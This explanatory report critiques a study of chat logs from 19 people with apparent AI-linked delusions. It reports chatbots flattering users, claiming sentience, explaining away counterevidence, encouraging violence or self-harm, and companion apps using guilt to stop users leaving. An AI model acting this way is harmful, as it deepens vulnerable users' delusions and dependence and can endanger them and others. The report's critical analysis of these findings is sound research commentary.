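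The codebook, the prompt, the annotation software and the analysis code are public. The team also lists a dataset of the model's labels among the paper's contributions. Other researchers can apply the codes to new logs, but they cannot check most of the labels against the messages because the full transcripts are private. The excerpts available for *DelusionEval* allow a partial check, although the team writes in that paper's limitations section that it releases only code.

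One public website uses the codebook in a way the researchers did not test. According to *How the Analysis Works*, visitors paste in a conversation, and Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, looks for the 28 codes. The site's operator acknowledges that nobody has validated this model for the task, and that applying the codes to one person's transcript goes beyond their original purpose. The site allows a "high" confidence label only for codes where the human raters' kappa was above .7. But kappa here measures how well people agreed with one another, not how well a model applies the code. The code for facilitating violence would easily qualify for the "high" label, though people confirmed only 3 of the 10 messages that Gemini flagged for it.

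## How often did the chatbots flatter and affirm?

On average across the 19 participants, 65.0% of the chatbot's messages were coded as praise and encouragement, the most common of the 28 codes. Two other kinds of sycophancy each appeared in more than a third of messages. The table gives the frequencies Moore and colleagues report and the results of their check against human raters.

| What the chatbot did | Participant average | Messages the model flagged | Confirmed by raters in the validation sample |
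|---|---|---|---|
| Praised, encouraged or reassured the user | 65.0% | 134,628 | 15 of 18 |
| Ascribed grand significance to the user or their ideas | 37.5% | 75,450 | 4 of 13 |
| Summarised what the user had said | 36.3% | 78,264 | 3 of 9 |
| Claimed a unique connection with the user | 7.7% | 19,940 | 7 of 11 |
| Said that others admire the user | 3.6% | 10,390 | 0 of 2 |
| Explained away counterevidence | 2.7% | 6,145 | No estimate |

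A few heavy users do not account for these rates. Of the roughly 210,600 chatbot messages in the logs, 64% had the affirmation code, almost the same as the average across participants. Every participant received at least five messages with each of the three most common codes.

### What each code covers

The affirmation code is broad enough to include "You're on the right track" and reassurance about the user's feelings, even without praise. It excludes polite phrases such as "Let me know if you'd like any changes!" that express no view of the user or their ideas.

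Grand significance is meant to be much narrower. It covers claims that the user or an idea in the chat has historical, cosmic or spiritual importance, and excludes ordinary compliments and remarks about usefulness or novelty. One chatbot told a user, "You birthed the age of conscious emergence." In another example from the paper, the chatbot told a user that their idea was the kind of thing that becomes "multibillion-dollar IP" (intellectual property). This fits the definition less well because the praise, though extravagant, is about commercial value.

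In a reflective summary, the chatbot restates the user's message, without being asked, to show understanding. For instance, after a user described a magnetic energy system, the chatbot replied that they had "essentially outlined a system" and went through what the system did.

The code for others' admiration includes predictions that people will admire the user. One chatbot said the user would be interviewed, monitored a little, eventually trusted and "then probably heavily recruited".

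The last code covers explaining away evidence that contradicts the story of the conversation. When a first test did not give the hoped-for result, a chatbot replied that the idea was not wrong and that they were "still in Phase 1 of physical verification". In another log, about AI sentience, the participant cited articles and accounts from people they knew as counterevidence. The chatbot dismissed these and persuaded the participant that their discovery had put them in danger.

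The 2.7% for this code is a share of all chatbot messages, most of which probably had no counterevidence to dismiss. The rate when there was counterevidence is probably higher, but the paper does not report it.

### How the tactics combine

While reading the logs, Moore and colleagues noticed that chatbots often combined these behaviours. A chatbot would restate and extend what the user had said, praise it, and then tell the user that they were unique or that the idea had great implications. In one exchange, the user suggested that an AI's inability to feel stillness might prevent it from being sentient. The chatbot offered to explore the idea and called it "a huge potential angle in both AI research and philosophy".

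The rates of the five sycophancy codes in the frequency table add up to about 145%, and a little over 70% of messages had at least one sycophancy code. So messages with any of these codes had about two of them on average.

The paper does not report how often the whole sequence occurred. The sequence would be hard to count with these codes, because a restatement that adds much new content does not qualify as a reflective summary, and no other code covers extending the user's idea.

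### Two inconsistencies in the paper

The paper's introduction reports sycophancy in "more than 80%" of chatbot messages, but the caption of the figure it cites gives "more than 70%". The frequency table doesn't show which is right, because messages can have several codes and the listed rates are consistent with any total from 65% to 100%. The lower number is safer to quote, since Moore and colleagues also use it in the official summary on their website, which cites the FAccT version of the paper.

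Affirmation (65.0%) is far more common than reflective summary (36.3%), and grand significance has a slightly higher participant average than reflective summary. But both the paper and the summary mentioned above also call reflective summary the most common sycophancy code.

A late change to the cutoffs could explain both mistakes. Reflective summary is one of the codes with the higher cutoff of 9. With a lower cutoff, many more messages would have counted as summaries, which might have put that code first and pushed the total above 80%. This is a guess, because the paper does not explain either mistake.

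### What happens after allowing for labelling errors

Multiplying each rate by the code's precision, the share of flagged messages that human raters confirmed in validation, gives a rough correction. This calculation is not from the paper.

For grand significance, 4 of 13 flagged messages were correctly flagged, a precision of 31%. If that precision held for all the flagged messages, the participant average would fall from 37.5% to about 12%. With so few messages, the true precision could plausibly be from 13% to 58%, which would put the corrected rate between about 5% and 22%.

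Even that range assumes that the raters were right, and they often disagreed about this code. No message received it from all three. Two of them rejected it for a message in which a chatbot told a user that their painted self-portrait expressed "infinite potential" and a "divine feminine soul". In a later comment, the team called this a mistake, apparently by those two. Counting the label as correct for that message would raise the estimate to about 14%.

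A corrected rate of 12% would still mean a lot of grandiose praise. Even at the bottom of the range, nearly 10,000 chatbot messages would have contained it.

Flags for affirmation were more reliable. Raters confirmed 15 of 18 flagged messages, a precision of .83, which lowers the estimated rate from 65.0% to about 54%, with a plausible range of 40% to 61%. Affirmation accounts for most of the overall figure of 70%, so that figure is more trustworthy than it would be if it depended mainly on the weaker codes.

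The same correction would lower the rate of reflective summaries from 36.3% to about 12%, with a range of 4% to 23%. The validation sample does not support the 3.6% figure for others' admiration, because the raters rejected both flagged messages and found no true cases among the other 18.

### Why "insincere flattery" is the wrong description

Small (2026), in *Stanford Researchers Analyzed 391,562 AI Chatbot Messages. What They Found Is Disturbing*, wrote that the chatbots displayed "insincere flattery in more than 70% of their messages". That claim goes well beyond what the team measured, because the 70% includes reassurance and paraphrase, which need not be flattering.

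The annotator model did not have to decide whether praise was deserved, either. If a user fixed a fault in a spreadsheet and the chatbot said they had done a good job, the message would count as affirmation. "Insincere" also implies that the chatbot hid a different opinion, and none of the codes tests for that.

The word "sycophancy" is easy to misread this way because in everyday use it means flattery for gain. Moore and colleagues use it for behaviour "oriented toward alignment, affirmation, and elevation of the user", whether or not that behaviour is excessive. In *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) point out that researchers have also used the term for agreeing with false claims, praising users too much and withholding criticism. *Characterizing the spiral*, a paper on how AI-associated delusions might develop, notes that in that field the word can mean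 validating a belief, elaborating on it, effusiveness or emotional mirroring.

The chatbots praised, reassured, paraphrased or otherwise built up the user in more than 70% of their messages.

### Do chatbots affirm other people as often?

The best available comparison is with two studies of how chatbots answer ordinary requests for advice. Myra Cheng of Stanford is the first author of both and one of the 14 people who wrote the chat log paper.

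Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, published in *Science*, tested 11 models on 11,587 prompts. They measured how often a reply explicitly endorsed something the user had done or planned to do. There were three sets of prompts:

- **General advice.** The first set had 3,027 open-ended questions that people had also answered. The human answers endorsed the user's action 39% of the time, and the models' rate was "48% higher".
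- **Conflicts in which the user was at fault.** The team took 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, all of which the community had judged to be in the wrong. The models endorsed the user's behaviour in 51% of cases.
- **Harmful actions.** The last set had 6,560 statements about things such as deception, self-harm and irresponsible behaviour. The models endorsed 47% of them.

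The "48% higher" probably means 48 percentage points, because the article's chart labels each model with its difference from the 39% human baseline. That would put the models at about 87%, while a relative increase of 48% would put them at about 58%. The article's widely quoted headline finding that AI affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did is ambiguous in the same way.

In *ELEPHANT*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026) used the same 3,027 advice questions to measure a wider range of behaviour. Yang and colleagues used the ELEPHANT benchmark to track social flattery through the stages of training. ELEPHANT builds on the sociologist Erving Goffman's idea of "face", the self-image people want to maintain in front of others. A chatbot can protect a user's face by affirming them or avoiding anything that might challenge them.

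In ELEPHANT, the 11 models validated the user's feelings or perspective in 72% of replies, while people did so in 22%. The models accepted the user's framing of the problem in 88% of replies, compared with 60% for people. GPT-4o, the model behind most of the chat logs, validated users in about 78% of replies, 56 points above the human rate. The researchers tested a version from November 2024, so the unusually sycophantic update of April 2025 cannot explain the result.

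The benchmark also tests whether models are sycophantic or merely kind. The researchers presented each of 1,591 conflicts twice, once from the perspective of the person the community had cleared and once from the wrongdoer's. On average, the models told both people they were not at fault in 48% of cases. A model with a consistent moral view, even an unusually lenient one, should not do this so often. Moore and colleagues had no equivalent test, because each log contains only the participant's side.

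### Why the rates cannot be ranked

The affirmation rate in the chat logs looks ordinary beside these results:

| Study | What counted | Chatbots | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moore and colleagues | Praise, encouragement or reassurance in any chatbot message | 65% | Not measured |
| Cheng and colleagues in *Science* | Endorsing the user's action, in replies that took a side | About 87% | 39% |
| Cheng and colleagues in *ELEPHANT* | Validating the user's feelings or perspective | 72% | 22% |

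The two benchmark results come from the same questions and overlapping sets of models, but they differ by about 15 points because they measure different things. The figures therefore don't show that the participants received less flattery than other people do.

The denominators also differ. The *Science* study left out replies that neither clearly endorsed nor clearly rejected the user's action. On the advice questions, that left 885 of 3,027 replies for the median model. A rate of 87% among those would be about a quarter of all the replies. Moore and colleagues divided by every chatbot message, including answers to routine requests that offered little to praise.

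The benchmarks also consist of single replies to people asking for personal advice. The chat logs mix advice, fiction, technical work and romance, often with hundreds of earlier messages that could affect the next reply. A chatbot may be more affirming after a long conversation than at the start, and benchmarks of single replies cannot measure this.

The studies also used different judges. ELEPHANT used GPT-4o to label replies, and three experts checked 450 of its labels. GPT-4o's agreement with the expert majority, measured by kappa, was at least .65 on every measure. In the chat log study, the annotator model's kappa with the human majority was .50 for affirmation and .24 for grand significance.

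The human baselines also have limits. Strangers who answer questions online can be blunter than a friend, and the Reddit verdicts reflect the norms of one largely Western community, so these baselines may make the chatbots look more unusual than a comparison with friends or counsellors would. The comparison may also become outdated quickly, since *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) found less sycophancy in ChatGPT-5 than in ChatGPT-4o.

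Chatbots often affirm users, so the 65% figure does not show that these 19 people's conversations were unusual. Claims that the user has grand significance are more likely to be unusual, because a chatbot answering an ordinary request for advice has little reason to tell the user they are cosmically important. But neither benchmark measures such claims, and the code for them is one of the least reliable in the chat log study.

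### When affirmation is appropriate

Some of the behaviour the codes count is also good supportive practice. Counsellors learn reflective listening, which means restating what a person has told them to check that they have understood and to show that they are listening. The codebook's cues for a reflective summary include "it sounds like...", which a counsellor might also say.

*FIGS* (2026), which presents a rival test for longer conversations, similarly criticises the ELEPHANT benchmark for counting warmth as sycophancy. One of its experiments used cold replies designed to score as low as possible on three of ELEPHANT's measures. The replies passed both ELEPHANT and the new test's own measure of sycophancy, but most failed a separate measure of whether a reply gives suitable validation. A chatbot could therefore do well on ELEPHANT by being unhelpfully cold. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge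 in *ELEPHANT* that validation may comfort one person and mislead another, and that the ideal rate is unknown.

In one experiment in the *Science* article, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns. Those given a sycophantic version ended up about 25% more convinced that they were right, and about 10% less willing to make amends, than those given a non-sycophantic one. In another experiment, 804 people imagined themselves in a conflict and read replies that varied in content and tone. Replies that endorsed their behaviour had similar effects whether the style was warm and human-like or neutral and machine-like, which suggests that endorsement matters more than tone. Both experiments involved ordinary adults judging everyday disputes, and neither tested whether affirmation can cause delusions.

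Someone with a developing delusion may need support that also challenges their beliefs. Moore and colleagues cite psychological models of psychosis in which an exaggerated idea is more likely to become a delusion if other people validate it without testing it against reality. For example, a therapist can acknowledge a person's fear of being watched while questioning whether anyone is watching them.

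None of the 28 codes records whether a chatbot questioned a user's belief. A message that sympathised with the user's fear would receive the affirmation code even if it then disputed the cause of that fear. The code for endorsing a delusion is a closer measure of harmful agreement. It applied to 29.4% of chatbot messages on average, less than half the rate for affirmation. Raters confirmed the code in 9 of the 12 flagged messages they checked.

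## How did the chatbots respond to love and to talk of being conscious?

The annotator model labeled 45,086 chatbot messages and 24,678 user messages as showing romantic interest. On average across participants, chatbots claimed or implied that they were sentient in 21.2% of their messages. Every participant treated the chatbot as a person at some point.

The table lists the counts and averages Moore and colleagues report, the overall shares calculated from them, and the results of the check against human raters.

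| What the message did | Messages flagged | Share of all that side's messages | Participant average | Participants with at least five | Confirmed by raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User expressed romantic interest | 24,678 | 13.6% | 5.8% | 15 | 9 of 12 |
| Chatbot expressed romantic interest | 45,086 | 21.4% | 9.1% | 14 | 11 of 12 |
| User expressed friendship | 37,392 | 20.7% | 21.6% | 19 | 5 of 12 |
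| Chatbot expressed friendship | 21,580 | 10.2% | 10.8% | 18 | 1 of 6 |
| User implied that the chatbot is sentient | 38,029 | 21.0% | 20.6% | 19 | 7 of 12 |
| User treated the chatbot as a person | 35,382 | 19.6% | 18.7% | 19 | 10 of 13 |
| Chatbot claimed or implied that it is sentient | 50,613 | 24.0% | 21.2% | 18 | 13 of 14 |

Romance is concentrated in the larger logs, while claims of sentience are spread much more evenly. The friendship figures are the least reliable. For example, the model wrongly labeled a chatbot's "Roger that, Commander Data" as a sign of friendship.

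The chatbots sent more romantic messages than the users did, but that does not mean they started the romances. If a user writes "go on" in the middle of a love scene, that message is not romantic by itself, but the chatbot's next reply probably is.

The paper reports in its results section that all 19 participants expressed romantic interest, but it gives the number as 15 in its recommendations. The lower number matches the frequency table, which includes only people with at least five messages flagged as romantic interest. The other four participants presumably had between one and four each. Raters rejected a quarter of the romantic-interest flags they checked, so one or two flags in a log are weak evidence, and 15 is the better figure.

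### What counted as a claim of sentience

A message counted if the chatbot claimed any feeling or intention, such as "I love you" or "I wanted this to happen", even if it did not say it was conscious. The definition excludes figures of speech, such as "I understand what you are saying", and mystical language with no clear mental state, such as "I am the lattice". The paper's examples range from "I believe in you, with every ounce of my soul" to "This isn't standard AI behavior. This is emergence." The 21.2% includes both kinds of message, so it is not the share in which a chatbot said it was conscious. It also includes lines the chatbot wrote in character, because this code has no exclusion for fiction.

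The two codes for users' beliefs, personhood and sentience, measure nearly the same thing. The personhood code includes messages that imply the chatbot has feelings or is conscious, except for playful or hypothetical remarks. It should therefore apply about as often as the sentience code, or more often, but the model applied it to 2,647 fewer messages, so the labels are evidently not entirely consistent.

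All 19 participants wrote this way, which is less surprising than it sounds because the study included only logs that showed signs of delusion, and both codes were among those signs.

### Romantic partners and scientific collaborators

While reading the logs, Moore and colleagues noticed two groups of participants. Some saw the chatbot as a friend with whom they were discovering fantastic technologies, and others had a romantic or erotic relationship with it. One user who expressed friendship thanked the chatbot for being "the best mental lab partner a monkey could ask for".

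The groups are based on an impression from reading, and they overlap, since all 19 participants expressed friendship. Romance was also less central than the count of 15 suggests. The team listed romantic attachment as a main theme in only three logs, although its summaries of two others mention love or sexual roleplay. In one of the three, a participant who was writing a screenplay grew attached to a recurring character and had the chatbot play it. The participant fell in love after the chatbot produced love letters.

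Some of the people Yang and colleagues interviewed for the companion study also described romantic attachments they had not set out to find. Scientific American's *Truth, Romance and the Divine* reports similar findings by the psychiatrist Hamilton Morrin and his colleagues. In their study of delusional spirals, the common themes were a revelation about the nature of reality, a belief that the AI was sentient or divine, and a romantic bond or other attachment to it. Morrin thinks these are old types of delusion that the chatbots' replies have shaped and reinforced.

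Participants often worried about losing "their" chatbot, and some of their rituals were meant to carry its memory from one conversation to the next. One participant asked for a text that would preserve the chatbot's personality despite safeguards. The chatbot wrote a description of a "mythic, poetic, sensuous, holy, and untamed" woman, which the participant pasted into several conversations and kept revising. The chatbot then claimed that the text had caused "emergent behavior".

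A more ordinary explanation for why such a ritual might seem to work is that the model tends to write as a character described at the start of a conversation. Someone who already believed in a lasting being could easily take the familiar voice as proof.

The fear that a company would erase the chatbot came up repeatedly, and the team thought it fuelled some participants' delusions about AI developers. One participant told the chatbot they would stop paying the corporation that kept it "enslaved". Believing that a chatbot is sentient may therefore sometimes give people a reason to stop using it, or at least to stop paying for it.

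### What "7.4 times more likely" means

After a user expressed romantic interest, the odds that the chatbot would do the same in the next three messages were 7.4 times as high, and the odds that it would claim or imply sentience were 3.9 times as high. The caption of the paper's figure explains that both numbers are odds ratios. The paper and the summary by Moore and colleagues on the project's website describe them as "7.4x more likely" and 3.9 times more likely, but the increase in probability is much smaller. Chatbots expressed romantic interest in 21.4% of all their messages, and 7.4 times that would be 158%, which is impossible for a probability.

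The probabilities behind these ratios are not in the paper's text, but they can be estimated from the message counts. The calculation and the table below are not from the paper.

1. By the study's formula, the baseline chance of at least one romantic chatbot message in a three-message window is 1 − (1 − .214)³, or about 51%.
2. The odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Here they are .514 / .486, or 1.06. Multiplying by 7.4 gives 7.84.
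3. Odds of 7.84 correspond to a probability of 7.84 / 8.84, or about 89%.

The estimated chance of a romantic reply therefore rises from 51% to 89%, which is 1.7 times the baseline.

| What the user did | What the chatbot did within three messages | Baseline | Reported odds ratio | Estimated chance | Times the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expressed romantic interest | Expressed romantic interest | 51% | 7.4 | 89% | 1.7 |
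| Expressed romantic interest | Claimed or implied sentience | 56% | 3.9 | 83% | 1.5 |
| Treated the chatbot as a person | Claimed or implied sentience | 56% | 2.3 | 75% | 1.3 |
| Treated the chatbot as a person | Expressed romantic interest | 51% | 1.5 | 61% | 1.2 |
| Treated the chatbot as a person | Misrepresented its abilities | 78% | 1.3 | 82% | 1.05 |

The figure's caption supports this method. It gives a baseline of over 35% for users' romantic interest, and the same formula gives 35.6%.

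However, the factor of 1.7 is probably too low, because the study's formula overstates the baseline. A typical window contains two chatbot replies, and the chance that at least one is romantic would be 38% if romantic replies were scattered at random and 21% if they always came in pairs. The true baseline is probably between those figures, which would make a romantic reply about 2.3 to 4.1 times as likely as usual.

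Even then, much of the increase may come from pooling the logs, because "usual" means the average over all of them, including requests for help with ordinary tasks. The romance codes also cover roleplay, so a chatbot that continued a love scene at the user's request would count as returning the user's interest.

The sentience figure, 3.9, is even harder to interpret. A chatbot's declaration of love counts as both romance and a claim of sentience, so the figure may largely repeat the finding about romance. To separate the two, the team would have to count only claims of sentience that aren't declarations of love.

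Users expressed fewer delusions after a romantic message, with an odds ratio of 0.4. By the same method, that means a fall from about 39% to 21%. This fits the division into romantic partners and scientific collaborators. But the delusion code excludes sexual roleplay unless the user explicitly endorses a delusion, which could explain some of the difference.

### Romance and the length of conversations

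Moore and colleagues also examined how long conversations continued after each kind of message. For each code, they fitted this equation to the messages it could apply to:

log(messages remaining) = β₀ + β₁ × code + β₂ × position + error

"Code" is 1 if the message has the code and 0 otherwise. "Position" is the fraction of the conversation completed, so a message halfway through has a position of 0.5. The equation uses the logarithm of the remaining length, so β₁ describes a ratio. A β₁ of 0.69 means that about twice as many messages remain when the code is present, because e^0.69 is about 2. A β₁ of 0.41 means that about 50% more remain.

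Conversations continued for more than twice as long after a romantic message from the user or the chatbot as after other messages at the same relative position. They continued for more than 50% longer after a chatbot claimed to be sentient.

The equation cannot establish that the romantic message came first and the long conversation followed. Halfway through, a conversation of 100 messages has 50 left and one of 200 has 100 left. Among messages at the same relative position, having twice as much left therefore means being in a conversation twice as long. The result shows that romantic messages tend to occur in long conversations, which is much how the paper's abstract puts it. The paper's conclusion goes further, saying that relational themes "promoted extremely long conversations", which the analysis does not show.

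The equation also doesn't separate differences between people from differences between conversations. Among participants with more than one conversation, participants' median conversation length ranged from 6 to 196 messages. If the people who had long conversations were also the romantic ones, their habits alone could produce the result. The team adjusted its error bars because messages from the same person are not independent, but with only 19 people, the error bars may still be too narrow.

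There are at least three possible explanations for the link:

- **The messages keep people talking.** A user may find it harder to leave a chatbot that says it loves them.
- **People who talk for longer elicit the messages.** Over a long conversation, users have more time to become attached and to ask for romantic replies, and the chatbot has more romantic text to continue.
- **Some kinds of conversation are both romantic and long.** A question about a spreadsheet is finished once someone has answered it, but a love story has no obvious end.

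The third explanation probably accounts for much of the result, because many of the logs include short, ordinary requests, but it does not rule out the others. Moore and colleagues acknowledge in the abstract that these topics could promote heavy use or result from it. Comparing a person's romantic conversations with equally open-ended ones by the same person, such as long discussions of physics, would be more informative.

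Conversation length is also an imperfect measure of engagement. Someone who pastes a ritual text into a new conversation to bring back the same character is continuing the relationship, but the old conversation would count as finished in the regression.

### Can a chatbot's emotional messages hold people?

Experiments with other chatbots suggest that they can, at least briefly. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined how companion apps, which offer friendship or romance with a chatbot, reply when a user says goodbye. In 200 conversations on each of six apps, GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with the chatbot and then said it was leaving.

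On five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies used an emotional tactic to delay the user, such as guilt or a hint of something still to come. The rate ranged from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on wellbeing, used none, so the rate across all six is 31%. The abstract describes the 37% as a share of "1,200 real farewells", but that figure leaves out Flourish, and simulated users said the goodbyes.

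The team then tested the effect on people. In one experiment, 1,161 people talked to a chatbot for 15 minutes, said goodbye and received one of six replies. They could then leave or stay for up to ten more minutes.

| Chatbot's reply to the goodbye | Further messages sent | Further time |
|---|---|---|
| A polite goodbye | 0.23 | 16 seconds |
| A plea that it existed only for the user and needed them | 0.93 | 42 seconds |
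| A hint that it had one more thing to say | 3.60 | 98 seconds |

The abstract says that manipulative replies increased engagement "by up to 14×", though the averages imply nearly 16 times as many messages. Either figure sounds more dramatic than the extra time people stayed, which was at most a minute and a half. The plea, which most resembles a declaration of love, had the smallest effect of the five manipulative replies. Curiosity and anger helped explain why people stayed, but enjoyment and guilt did not. In about three-quarters of the 250 continued conversations the researchers read, people repeated that they were leaving.

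These results show that a chatbot's reply can delay someone from leaving, but they don't show that affection kept the 19 participants in the Stanford study talking for hours. The results come from companion apps, which the team deliberately studied instead of general assistants such as ChatGPT, and none of the Stanford study's 28 codes records how a chatbot reacts to a goodbye.

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) studied longer use in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They adjusted the internal activity of an open model, Llama 3.1 70B, to make versions that differed in how strongly they sought a relationship with the user. The versions that sought one more strongly expressed emotion, claimed to have lived experiences and showed an interest in the user, much like the chatbots in the logs. The researchers randomly assigned 2,028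 UK adults to talk to one of five versions for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

People found the relationship-seeking versions more engaging than the cold ones, but the gap shrank from 11 points on a 100-point scale in the first session to 4 in the twentieth. Meanwhile, attachment to the warmer versions grew. Averaged over the month, people who used them were about 6 points sadder when conversations ended than people who used the cold ones, and this difference increased over the four weeks. By the end, their wish for AI companionship in future was also about 6 points stronger.

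The warmer versions also affected beliefs about consciousness. After the month, people who had used them rated AI 11 points higher on seeming conscious and 5 points higher on actually being conscious. A single conversation had no detectable effect on ratings of whether AI is actually conscious.

This is probably the finding most relevant to the chat logs, because it shows that a chatbot's emotional style can change what people believe about AI. The average change was small, though, and most participants still didn't think AI was truly conscious. The trial also can't settle the question about conversation length, because the researchers fixed how long people talked. But the trial does support the worry behind Moore and colleagues' proposal to forbid general chatbots from producing such messages.

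People in relationships with AI companions often give more practical reasons for staying. Those interviewed for *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026) said the companion was always available, took little effort and spared them the guilt of burdening other people. A chatbot that never said "I love you" could offer all of that, so a ban on romantic messages might leave much of the attraction intact.

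*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) suggests another possible reason, which is that people may feel responsible for a chatbot that appears to need them. The idea comes from attachment theory, the psychology of close bonds, and researchers have not yet tested it systematically on AI companions. But one participant in the chat log study seems to have felt something like this responsibility. After suggesting that the chatbot might have lied without knowing it, the participant wrote that "a better and true friend wouldn't just turn their back after one fight", and promised not to do so.

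## How did the chatbots respond to suicidal and violent statements?

When participants wrote about suicide or self-harm, the chatbots usually acknowledged their pain, but discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help only a little more than half the time. After violent statements, the chatbots encouraged violence twice as often as they discouraged it, according to the study's labels. These are the study's most serious findings, but they are based on a small number of messages and some of the least reliable labels.

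### Which statements counted

The analysis uses only the user messages that two researchers confirmed by hand, which were 69 of the 81 flagged as suicidal or self-harming and 82 of the 133 flagged as violent.

A message counted as suicidal only if it explicitly stated a present or future wish, intention or plan. One participant wrote, "I don't want to be here anymore. I feel too sad". The definition excludes past intentions, song lyrics and hints. Moore and colleagues point out that people may use euphemisms for suicide, so the logs probably contain more suicidal messages than the 69 counted.

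The violence code covers explicit threats, plans and wishes to hurt someone physically. It leaves out games, fiction, roleplay and violence towards the chatbot, but it includes acts that some cultures accept, such as spanking a child. The 82 messages may therefore not all be threats of serious violence, though some clearly are. One participant vowed to kill people at an AI company, which they believed had killed their AI girlfriend. The chatbot suggested trying to resurrect her first, which might have delayed an attack, but it also endorsed taking revenge with her at their side if they still wanted to afterwards.

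### The counts behind the percentages

The study added two imaginary trials when calculating its percentages for these three-message windows, so they are not simple shares. The whole numbers in the last column below come from working backwards from those percentages and do not appear in the paper.

| User's statement | What the chatbot did within three messages | Reported rate | Matching count |
|---|---|---|---|
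| Suicidal or self-harming | Acknowledged the feelings behind it | 66.2% | 47 of 69 |
| Suicidal or self-harming | Discouraged self-harm or gave outside resources | 56.4% | 40 of 69 |
| Suicidal or self-harming | Encouraged or facilitated self-harm | 9.9% | 7 of 69 |
| Violent | Validated the feelings behind it | 59.6% | 50 of 82 |
| Violent | Discouraged violence | 16.7% | 14 of 82 |
| Violent | Encouraged or facilitated violence | 33.3% | 28 of 82 |

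For example, the baseline chance of a reply that facilitates violence is about 0.3%, so 28 successes give (28 + 2 × 0.003) / (82 + 2), or 33.3%. With 27 successes the result would be 32.1%, and with 29 it would be 34.5%.

One sentence in the paper gives the rate of encouraging violence as 17%, but the figure it refers to and Moore and colleagues' summary on the project's website give 33.3%. Both sources give 16.7% as the rate of *discouraging* violence, so the 17% is probably that rate, used by mistake.

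The chatbots validated violent feelings in 50 of 82 windows and discouraged violence in 14, so in at least 36 windows they validated the feelings without discouraging violence. For self-harm, they validated the feelings without discouraging the act in at least 7 of 69 windows.

The same chatbot reply can count in more than one window. If a user makes a violent statement, gets a reply and then makes another violent statement, the chatbot's next reply falls within three messages of both statements. If user and chatbot take turns, as few as 14 replies could account for the 28 windows with encouragement of violence, and as few as four for the seven with encouragement of self-harm.

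### Acknowledging pain and endorsing an act

The 66.2% and 59.6% are not failure rates, because the codes for validating feelings cover replies that recognise the emotion behind an impulse without approving of the act, which can be good practice. Moore and colleagues cite clinical work suggesting that talking about thoughts of suicide or harming others can help patients. They distinguish this from indulging the fantasy itself, which may not help and could make things worse.

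Clinicians who test chatbots make a similar distinction. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) used the scoring guide from the VERA-MH (Validation of Ethical and Responsible AI in Mental Health) test. Under the guide, a chatbot should validate the user's experience "without reinforcing suicidal thinking". It can fail by dismissing or shaming the user, or by validating too much.

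The codes in the chat log study don't always separate the good replies neatly from the rest. The codebook uses one message, in which a chatbot pleads with a user not to sit alone with thoughts of self-harm, as its example of both discouraging self-harm and validating the feelings behind it. Its example of validating violent feelings is milder, and few counsellors would object to it. The chatbot tells a user that tension with another man could make things feel unsafe and praises the decision to set firm boundaries.

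Encouragement can also do harm without practical instructions. The code for facilitating self-harm includes methods and guidance, but its example is a lyrical message praising the user's resolve, so the reported 9.9% is not the rate at which chatbots explained how to self-harm. The code also excludes some advice that could be dangerous for a particular person, such as a message telling a user that they were legally free to stop taking medication unless a court had ordered it.

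### How few people the figures describe

Only three of the 19 participants had five or more suicidal messages, and two had five or more violent ones. The team listed self-harm as a main theme in just one log, which belonged to the participant who died.

The usual margins of error run from roughly 5% to 20% for 7 of 69 and from roughly 25% to 45% for 28 of 82, but the real uncertainty is wider because the messages came from so few people. A chatbot that has spent hours building a story about revenge with one user may answer ten of that user's violent messages in much the same way. The 33.3% could come mostly from one or two conversations that went badly wrong.

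The paper nevertheless says that "many" participants repeatedly experienced crisis while messaging the chatbot, and gives this as a reason to doubt that providing crisis-line numbers is enough. "Many" is generous, because the table identifies at most five people with five or more messages of either kind. Others may have had one to four such messages, or crises that they did not state explicitly.

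### How reliable are the labels on the replies?

The study relies on the annotator model's labels for the chatbots' replies. The next table shows the total for each reply code across all the logs and the results of the human check.

| What the chatbot did | Messages flagged in all logs | Participants with at least five | Confirmed by raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acknowledged self-harm feelings | 541 | 10 | 5 of 10 |
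| Discouraged self-harm | 475 | 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Facilitated self-harm | 106 | 5 | 3 of 10 |
| Validated violent feelings | 912 | 9 | 3 of 10 |
| Discouraged violence | 690 | 12 | 3 of 10 |
| Facilitated violence | 179 | 6 | 3 of 10 |

Raters rejected seven of the ten flagged messages for all three violence codes and for facilitating self-harm. Some of the rejected messages are hard to interpret. In one, a chatbot wrote about a future resurrection of a human body. The annotator model and one rater labeled this as encouraging suicide, but two raters disagreed. The team later commented that the message might not be about the user's own resurrection.

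It would be tempting to multiply the reported rates by 30%, which would leave about 8 windows with encouragement of violence and 2 with encouragement of self-harm. **But the 30% comes from messages flagged anywhere in the logs, and the model's precision could be quite different just after a crisis statement.**

An invented example shows why. Suppose a model catches 90% of the replies that encourage violence and wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the others. If one reply in 2,000 encourages violence, only about 31% of the model's flags will be correct. If one in ten does, which is more plausible just after a violent statement, 99% will be correct. But the model might also wrongly flag more replies there, because a reply to a violent statement is likely to mention violence. If it flagged one in five of the replies that don't encourage violence, only about a third of its flags would be correct.

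The check also can't show how many harmful replies the model missed. It found no missed cases for these six codes, but each code applies to fewer than one chatbot message in 200, so ten random messages would rarely include a true case.

Reading the replies would largely settle the matter. The windows around the 151 statements contain about 300 chatbot replies, or fewer if some windows overlap. The two researchers had already read 214 user messages for the same analysis, so reading the replies would not be much more work.

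### Which was more common overall?

Across all the logs, more flagged messages discourage self-harm than facilitate it (475 to 106), and the same is true of violence (690 to 179). Correcting each count for its measured precision would not reverse either comparison.

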